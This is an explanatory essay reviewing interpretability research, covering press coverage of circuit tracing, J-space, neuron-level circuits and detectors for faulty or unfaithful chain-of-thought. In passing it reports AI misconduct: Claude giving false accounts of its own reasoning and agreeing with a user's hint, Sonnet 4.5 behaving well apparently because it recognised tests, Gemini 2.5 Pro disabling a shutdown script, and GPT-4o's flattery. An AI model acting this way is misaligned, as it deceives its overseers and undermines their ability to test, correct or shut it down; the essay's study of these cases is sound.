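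Some readers objected to the announcement's language straight away. In a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, also headed *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one complained that the post overused words like "thinking" and "mind". Olah replied that the post was for a non-technical audience and that the papers, about 150 pages long in total, contained the research itself. Another reader answered that it was up to the authors to clarify what they meant by "think". That seems right, because non-technical readers are the least able to supply a missing qualification themselves.

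Another objection in the same discussion was that a model can't plan because it has nowhere to keep a plan between tokens. This is wrong because attention lets the model use a "rabbit" feature at the line break when it writes the rest of the line.

### The first news articles

When the papers came out, Fortune covered them in Kahn's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (2025), Time in Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, and VentureBeat in *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*.

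| Text | Main claim | Success rate | Substitute model | Outside researcher quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | Claude plans ahead and sometimes makes up its reasoning | No | No, but warns of artefacts | No |
| Kahn, Fortune | A "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding language models | No | Yes | No |
| Perrigo, Time | A new tool showed Claude planning ahead | No | No | No |
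| VentureBeat | AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies" | No | No | No |

Anthropic's announcement left out the success rate, so a reporter who relied on the announcement couldn't have known it. An outside researcher might have asked how many prompts had failed, but the three articles quoted only Olah and his colleague Joshua Batson. Kahn did go beyond the announcement, explaining that Anthropic had trained a different model, that the method only approximates what happens inside Claude, and that it doesn't capture attention, which the announcement doesn't mention.

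The outlets introduced other errors themselves. Perrigo wrote that the new tool shows "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits are active. This is fair for neurons, because anyone running the model can read their activations exactly. But the features and circuits come from a transcoder that reproduced Haiku's MLP outputs with an error of about 22%. Near the end of the article, Perrigo quotes Anthropic's admission that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description.

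The words "secretly" and "lies" in VentureBeat's coverage aren't in Anthropic's announcement either. Anthropic had written "bullshitting", which Frankfurt distinguishes from lying. Kahn also wrote that Claude can lie about its reasoning "in order to please a user". Anthropic had partly suggested this motive by describing the model's argument as "designed to agree with the user". The experiments don't show whether Haiku was trying to please the user or just trusting the hint.

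Kahn's most serious mistake reverses a result. Batson told him that the team had found no evidence of a calculation Claude claimed to have run. In the announcement, that finding is about the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily compute, but Kahn applied it to easier questions that Claude can answer more or less instantly. On the easier problem in that case study, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude doing the step it wrote down. Kahn may have been thinking of the sum 36 + 59, an easy question for which Claude does give a false account of its method.

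Some of the boldest wording came from Anthropic's own staff in interviews. Batson told VentureBeat that planning is "probably happening all over the place", which is recognisably a guess. But he also told Kahn that the method lets researchers "trace the entire reasoning process", which contradicts what Anthropic published the same day.

The coverage included some of the best evidence, which came from experiments where the researchers changed the model's internal state and saw its answer change. Perrigo described how suppressing "rabbit" led to a line ending in "habit", and VentureBeat described the swap from Texas to California. Kahn reported the findings but not the interventions behind them.

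### One sum, two conclusions

When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Haiku describes adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph instead shows one path that roughly estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. Anthropic wrote that Claude seems to be unaware of these "sophisticated" strategies.

The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder, in *New Research Reveals How AI "Thinks" (It Doesn't)* (2025), was much less impressed by the same result. She describes the model as free-associating numbers until the right one "vibes into place", and says its explanation is not even remotely what it did. She concludes that Claude has no self-awareness and is therefore nowhere near conscious. The New Savanna blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) transcribes the key passage.

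The method in the graph is unusual, but it is more exact than that. Suppose the estimate is 92 and is accurate enough to place the sum between 88 and 97. If the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to fix the answer because any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each final digit exactly once.

The model's explanation is also closer to the graph than Hossenfelder acknowledges. Both include combining the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5. The graph shows no carrying, but it leaves out part of the computation, so it can't prove that the model never carries.

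New Savanna agrees that Claude isn't conscious but rejects the argument that a wrong account of one's own method shows a lack of consciousness. In an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, four-year-olds crawled for about ten metres and then described how they had done it. They generally said they had moved both arms and then both legs, or the reverse. In fact, they had alternated each arm movement with a movement of the opposite leg. The children were certainly conscious, even though they described their own movements wrongly.

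Others thought the mismatch raised a question of trust. Mathew Ingram asked how anyone can rely on AI systems for important work if they make up accounts of what they did. The addition example is a good reason not to take a model's description of its method at face value, but a much weaker reason to distrust its answer, which was correct.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the same research as a sign that models without special training in reasoning "think" more deliberately than people had understood. It also included a diagram of the replacement model, which most of the coverage left out. Its interpretation is compatible with the narrower part of Hossenfelder's conclusion, because a system can combine intermediate results and still be unable to describe how it did so. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain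 arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it. That is plausible, though one sum can't show how often Claude's explanations differ from its methods.

### "J-space" and consciousness

The description of Hossenfelder's video says that current AI can't understand its own "thought processes". Later research makes this look too broad. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced that researchers had found a small set of internal patterns, the J-space, each linked to a word. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they had looked for the pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later.

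In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. By itself this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers had chosen the patterns for their tendency to produce particular words. In another test, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. That result is harder to explain by the same tendency, because neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

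Anthropic stated that its results don't show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything. But it opened the post with conscious access in the human brain, wrote that an active pattern means a word is "on its mind", and called Claude's internals "reminiscent of our own minds". *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that people who responded to the paper, whether favourably or unfavourably, often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. Anthropic had actually drawn an analogy with one theory of conscious thought, but it chose that analogy and built its presentation around it.

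Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported near the top that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. It also reported that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, but quoted no outside researcher. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, put "thoughts" in quotation marks and attributed the claim to the company. The headline of Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* said that the AI had created its own "brain space". It also said that the space "emerged on its own", a phrase from Anthropic's post. In the post, the phrase means that training produced the J-space without anyone designing it, but next to "created" it sounds as if the model made the space on its own initiative.

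By then, some commentators had grown tired of such announcements. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, responded to the news that Anthropic could monitor Claude's thoughts with "Again?" and pointed to the 2025 case studies. Newport, in *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?*, mocked the "lavishly produced" animated film that came with the report and the excited posts that followed it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* complained that press releases and research are becoming hard to tell apart. It also called the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, an objection that applies to claims about consciousness but does not affect the change from 8 legs to 6.

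Unlike the March 2025 announcement, the July post came with commentary from outside experts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) described several close similarities to the human brain, discussed their limits and proposed further tests. They had exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey while the report was still being revised, and the revisions were partly a response to their queries. Anthropic chose the commentators, so their commentary isn't the same as independent review, but it gave reporters informed outsiders to quote.

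### Headlines about readable neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis.

The essay's most quotable figure, that 99–100% of neurons are easy to interpret, refers to the last layer of one improved image model. In China, 高 (2026) announced in the headline of *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!") that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. On the same day, DeepTech深科技 (2026) put the share of neurons with explainable functions at 90% in the headline of *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* ("Is AI about to crack the AI black box?"). This coverage presented a figure for one layer as a figure for AI in general. But Cammarata had encouraged broad readings with an unhedged title and a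 summary that extends the claim to models with trillions of parameters.

According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review's report included both enthusiasts and sceptics. It reported one researcher's view that this was the most important AI paper of the year. It also reported that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%.

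The 99% and the 0.01% measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Someone could recognise nearly every part of an engine without knowing how the parts work together. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) gave the optimists some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though this result also concerns a model's parts more than how they work together.

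Hilton's estimate fits badly with what Batson told Kahn in March 2025, that in "another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people think. The estimate appeared with about five months of that period left, though nobody has offered a comparable percentage for people.

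## Is circuit tracing the most promising route?

Whether circuit tracing is the best current route to understanding language models depends on what the understanding is for. Circuit tracing has its best record in discovery, such as finding out how a model writes rhymes. Simpler tools have so far done more to help companies decide whether a new model is safe to release, a decision they may have to make within weeks. Some researchers hope to explain an entire network one day, but it is still unclear which method, if any, could lead to that.

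### Finding mechanisms nobody was looking for

Most methods for looking inside a model require a starting guess. To train a probe for an upcoming rhyme, someone must already suspect that the model stores the rhyme early. An attribution graph needs only a prompt and an output token, so it can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, but a graph led them to conclude that it plans them. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 turned up in a journal citation, where few people would have thought to look for arithmetic.

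The method is also fast once the transcoder exists. A practised reader can often spot the key steps in a good graph within minutes, although a full reading takes longer. By contrast, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) points out that a DeepMind team needed months in 2023 to find a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Training a CLT is expensive, but a lab only has to do it once per model.

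Many older circuit searches produce a diagram of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and Barez and colleagues note that most of these components mean little by themselves. They also write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. This suggests that incomplete explanations are a problem for the whole field, although the figure measures something different from a replacement score.

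Supporters can add that researchers have measured the flaws of circuit tracing and started to reduce them. Error nodes show how much of a prediction the transcoder missed, and a PLT graph can expose steps that a CLT has collapsed. Kamath and colleagues partly filled the attention gap within four months. The Anthropic researchers regard CLTs as an interim step, so a better substitute network could replace the CLT without much change to the tracing or the interventions.

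Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which moved away from this kind of work in a change of strategy announced in December 2025, still gives it some credit. Nanda (2025) summarised the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The full text lists the use of CLTs to discover implicit planning among the successes of learned features. It also recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs and can generate the graphs easily.

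This case lacks a comparison between what one team discovers with attribution graphs and what another discovers with only prompts, probes and steering. The 2025 papers don't include one. The rhyme research suggests that the tools work well together. The hypothesis came from a graph, and other researchers then tested it on open models with patching and steering, which don't need a transcoder.

### Anthropic's newer tools

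Anthropic's most prominent interpretability result of 2026, the J-space, came from a different tool, the Jacobian lens. As Barez and colleagues explain, the lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. It then averages this effect over many prompts and positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

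To list the words that the model's current state tends to promote, now or later, researchers multiply the state by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into word scores. This method doesn't require training a substitute network, and it has no error nodes.

The lens has its own limits. It works with single tokens, so a concept such as "photoperiodism" might appear only as "photo". In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. It also doesn't show how one concept influences another. On the Dallas prompt it might show "Texas" in the middle layers, but a researcher would need further experiments to find out whether "Dallas" caused it to appear. An attribution graph immediately proposes an answer.

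Jack Lindsey, first author of the Haiku paper, also uses a wide mix of tools. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic typically takes an interesting behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and prefills (writing the start of the model's answer for it) until the team works out what is going on. These examples don't show which tool Anthropic's researchers used most in 2026, but they suggest that the company isn't relying on attribution graphs alone and that its best-known recent finding didn't depend on a CLT.

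### Detecting faulty reasoning

If attribution graphs capture something real about a computation, people should be able to do some things better with the graphs than without them. Two research teams have tested this on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for mistakes in individual reasoning steps. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step. They then measured properties of each graph, such as how many features were active, how strong they were and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to identify wrong steps from these measurements.

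Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, looked for written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They traced small graphs for selected words in each sentence and combined these into a compact internal account of the reasoning. They then measured how far this account differed from one based on the model's representation of the written text, and treated a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

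The table compares both methods with the best alternative that didn't use circuits. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a classifier rates a randomly chosen faulty step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50.

| Task | Measure | With graphs | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in arithmetic | AUROC | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Errors in true/false logic | AUROC | 75.9 | 58.8 |
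| Errors in school maths problems (GSM8K) | AUROC | 70.2 | 62.6 |
| Unfaithful reasoning, logic (LogicQA) | Accuracy | 69.0% | 57.5% |
| Unfaithful reasoning, facts (TruthfulQA) | Accuracy | 78.0% | 67.8% |
| Unfaithful reasoning, algebra (AQuA) | Accuracy | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Unfaithful reasoning, biology (HLE-Bio) | Accuracy | 78.0% | 70.2% |

The graph-based methods won every comparison, which is good evidence that the graphs contain useful information. (The text of the second paper puts the gain on AQuA at 5.4 points, but its table supports only 3.3.)

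Neither method is ready for practical use, though. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues would flag about 80% of the correct steps in school maths if it were set to catch 95% of the errors. On the logic task, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong, catching 95% of the errors would mean about 79,000 false alarms for every 190 errors caught. The classifier also transferred badly. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on school maths, below the best simple alternative. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation to serve as a practical verifier. When Shen and colleagues tried it, it ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. Their own version used roughly half the peak memory.

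It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. Some of the numbers given to Zhao and colleagues' classifier, such as the model's confidence in the next token, don't require a graph. Removing the numbers that describe the graph's shape lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9. A fairer test would compare the full method with a classifier that is given the active transcoder features but not the connections between them.

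A deeper problem with the unfaithfulness test is that its labels come from human annotators, who judged which reasoning was unfaithful from signs they could observe. Nobody knows for certain what the model did internally, so the detector may have learned to predict human suspicion rather than unfaithfulness.

Neither classifier needs anyone to label a feature or write a narrative. The results support using graphs as data for an automated monitor, but they don't show that people understand the model. One case study by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to showing this. The model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier's warning led the researchers to an unusually active feature for multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. A useful explanation should make this kind of correction possible, though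 this is only one example.

### Why DeepMind changed course

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls judging them this way a serious tactical mistake, because nobody knew what a lower but still imperfect error would let researchers do. The same question applies to the reconstruction error of Haiku's CLT.

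The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. Harm and topic detectors built from a few readable features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data, though the team had predicted they would. Using the autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly. They were good at finding unexpected things, but a researcher who already knew what to study usually did better by building a dataset for it. The team expects these lessons to apply to transcoders too.

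Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also influenced DeepMind's team. On Anthropic's existing safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector might have contained something that promotes bad behaviour, though DeepMind's team doubts it. The steering experiment contributed to a decision about a frontier model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering at this task.

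Another case needed no access to the model's internals. In a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looks like an attempt at self-preservation. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Written reasoning can mislead, as the cosine example showed, but changing the prompt tested their conclusion separately.

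Nanda gives two broader reasons for the change. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, and most existing methods work poorly on long reasoning and on agents acting in complex environments. The second is a serious problem for circuit tracing, which explains one token at a time. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and each graph takes an hour, one person would need about five working years to trace them all, so someone has to know in advance which tokens matter.

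The team now asks researchers to choose a goal relevant to safety, pick a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. One commenter objected that this could steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but says its own members disagree about how many.

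DeepMind's team and Anthropic disagree less than it first appears. For DeepMind's team, a task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do and checking the result, which is how Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of a limited research budget should go to methods as elaborate as training a CLT.

### What a release decision needs

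In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), who works on language models at Stanford, defends the field but reports no clear success in safety. He points out that interpretability research has improved model designs and that other once-unfashionable areas, such as neural networks, later transformed AI. But when GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no publicly known use of circuit analysis.

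Potts wrote this in August 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 audit. That audit is probably the kind of success the essay was missing, though it is a success for steering rather than circuit tracing. Potts would still base near-term safety judgements mainly on adversarial behavioural tests, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when those tests start to fail. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 failed sooner than that plan might suggest.

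In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a much higher target, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also bet strongly that the field would have something like an MRI scan for AI within 5–10 years, and cited the circuit results as a main reason for optimism. He acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, out of millions that probably exist.

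Amodei cites an exercise as evidence that interpretability can help find problems. One team planted a flaw in a model and others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise but notes that the investigators could search a training set containing obviously suspicious documents, so some of them may have found the flaw with little more than a good search engine.

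Detecting most problems reliably would require a method that rarely misses, and circuit tracing is far from that. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model has a 10% chance of hiding a serious flaw, and that tracing would find the flaw a quarter of the time if it were there. If the researchers find nothing, the chance of a flaw is still

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%$$

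If a method found 90% of flaws, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.1%. This is why Lindsey and colleagues treat a clean result as only modest evidence of safety. A positive finding can be much more valuable, because an intervention can then confirm it. For now, circuit tracing is more useful for investigating an existing suspicion than for clearing a model for release.

### Whether complex systems resist explanation

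Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes circuit tracing, wrongly treats AI models as clockwork. They compare models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections. They note that meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and that drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another.

Part of their argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a model could be compressed that much without losing anything important, they suggest, engineers could have built a far smaller one to begin with. The explanation leaves out the long tail of unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

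This argument is convincing against the hope of a short explanation for an entire model, but less so against an attribution graph, which explains a single prediction. On an average token, fewer than one in 100,000 of the features in Haiku's CLT are active, so one prediction could have a short explanation even if the model as a whole has none. The point about unusual cases still stands, as the request with scrambled spelling showed.

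Hendrycks and Hiscott also list earlier methods that caused excitement and then disappointment, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. A 2020 study found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. The list doesn't include circuit tracing, which was less than two months old when they wrote. The poor record of earlier methods is a reason to demand good evidence for a new one, but that evidence still has to be examined. They also open by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025, although their later discussion makes clear that the change applied to sparse autoencoders.

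They would rather start with patterns across many neurons and use them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. The steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit is a tool of this kind, so the audit supports their advice about what to use today. Potts rejects their pessimism about the longer term, arguing that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

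Nanda's position lies between these two. According to a summary of an interview by Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that networks have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, circuit tracing could keep finding real mechanisms like the step through Texas but never produce a complete account, because it finds only the readable part.

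### Circuits made of neurons

Errors in the replacement model limit what its graphs can explain, so anyone who wants a complete account has a reason to avoid it. The simplest alternative is to trace the original model's neurons. Researchers had mostly dismissed this because neuron circuits seemed far too large to read. In January 2026, researchers at Transluce and Stanford reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that much of this apparent size came from how others had measured the circuits.

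Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. Scoring each neuron's importance with a more accurate method than the usual one closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. The new method also takes one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

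The main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chose the right verb after a subject, as in "The parents are". The researchers kept the neurons in the circuit active, set the others to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If $m$ were 4.0 for $M$, 3.8 for $C$ and 0.2 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness would be 3.6 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.95. They also removed only the circuit to check that little of the preference survived. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position.

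This is impressive, and it avoids training a substitute network or relying on features that the model might not have. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model. They also found neurons for the intermediate steps in the state-capitals task and could steer the answer with them.

But the benchmark consists of four simple sentence patterns, and the comparison was with sparse autoencoders, not CLTs. The scoring method also holds attention patterns fixed, so, like an attribution graph, it can't show why the model attends where it does. Dropping the replacement model makes a circuit more faithful, but labels can still mislead readers, as the names for groups of neurons in the pill-advice jailbreak did.

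### Reading neurons directly

Researchers usually justify training a transcoder by saying that superposition makes single neurons represent several unrelated features. Cammarata disputes this in an October 2026 essay. Cammarata helped find one of the original examples of superposition, a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a "car" feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata looked again and found no later neuron that reads that combination.

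The essay's alternative explanation is that neurons grow like branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, because they wouldn't see the history that connects them.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Much of the increase may come from better tools and newer models, or from a change in what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far an auditor looks into weak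 activations and on whether closely related meanings count as one.

Early reactions to the essay were divided. If Cammarata is right, transcoders would lose their main justification, and researchers could avoid the risk that a CLT invents or skips steps. CLTs would still give shorter paths. A list of readable neurons also wouldn't explain how they work together, which a graph is meant to show.

Researchers could compare neuron circuits with cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs on an open model that already has a CLT. Two groups would study the same random prompts, one using neuron circuits and the other using CLT graphs, and then predict the results of the same interventions. The group with the more accurate predictions would have the better explanation for practical purposes, regardless of which units are more natural.

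### Building models that people can explain

A different response is to train a model simple enough to explain from the start. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, based largely on the sparse transformers mentioned earlier, whose weights are mostly zero. A well-known 2022 circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

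Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. Full understanding should help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be honest or only pretending to be. Gao also expects knowledge of why a safety method works to remain useful when models change, whereas a method that works for unknown reasons could fail without warning.

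Every existing method falls far short of this standard. All of them score zero on the strictest tests that Gao and colleagues can devise, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests. Gao counts circuit tracing as part of the ambitious programme but says that it gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. The sparse models allow more rigour, but according to *Weight Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they take so much compute to train and run that nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. The circuits found in them can also mislead, as the pronoun tests showed.

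One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible in principle, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could learn. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Networks also contain parts that compensate when others fail, and parts that push against the right answer, which makes even approximate arguments difficult. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, since it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to future systems.

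Gao plans to start with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the recurring patterns found there to understand its successors. Researchers would then have to check whether the same patterns occur in frontier models that weren't designed to be interpretable. Attribution graphs could help with this because they already work on such models, at least some of the time.
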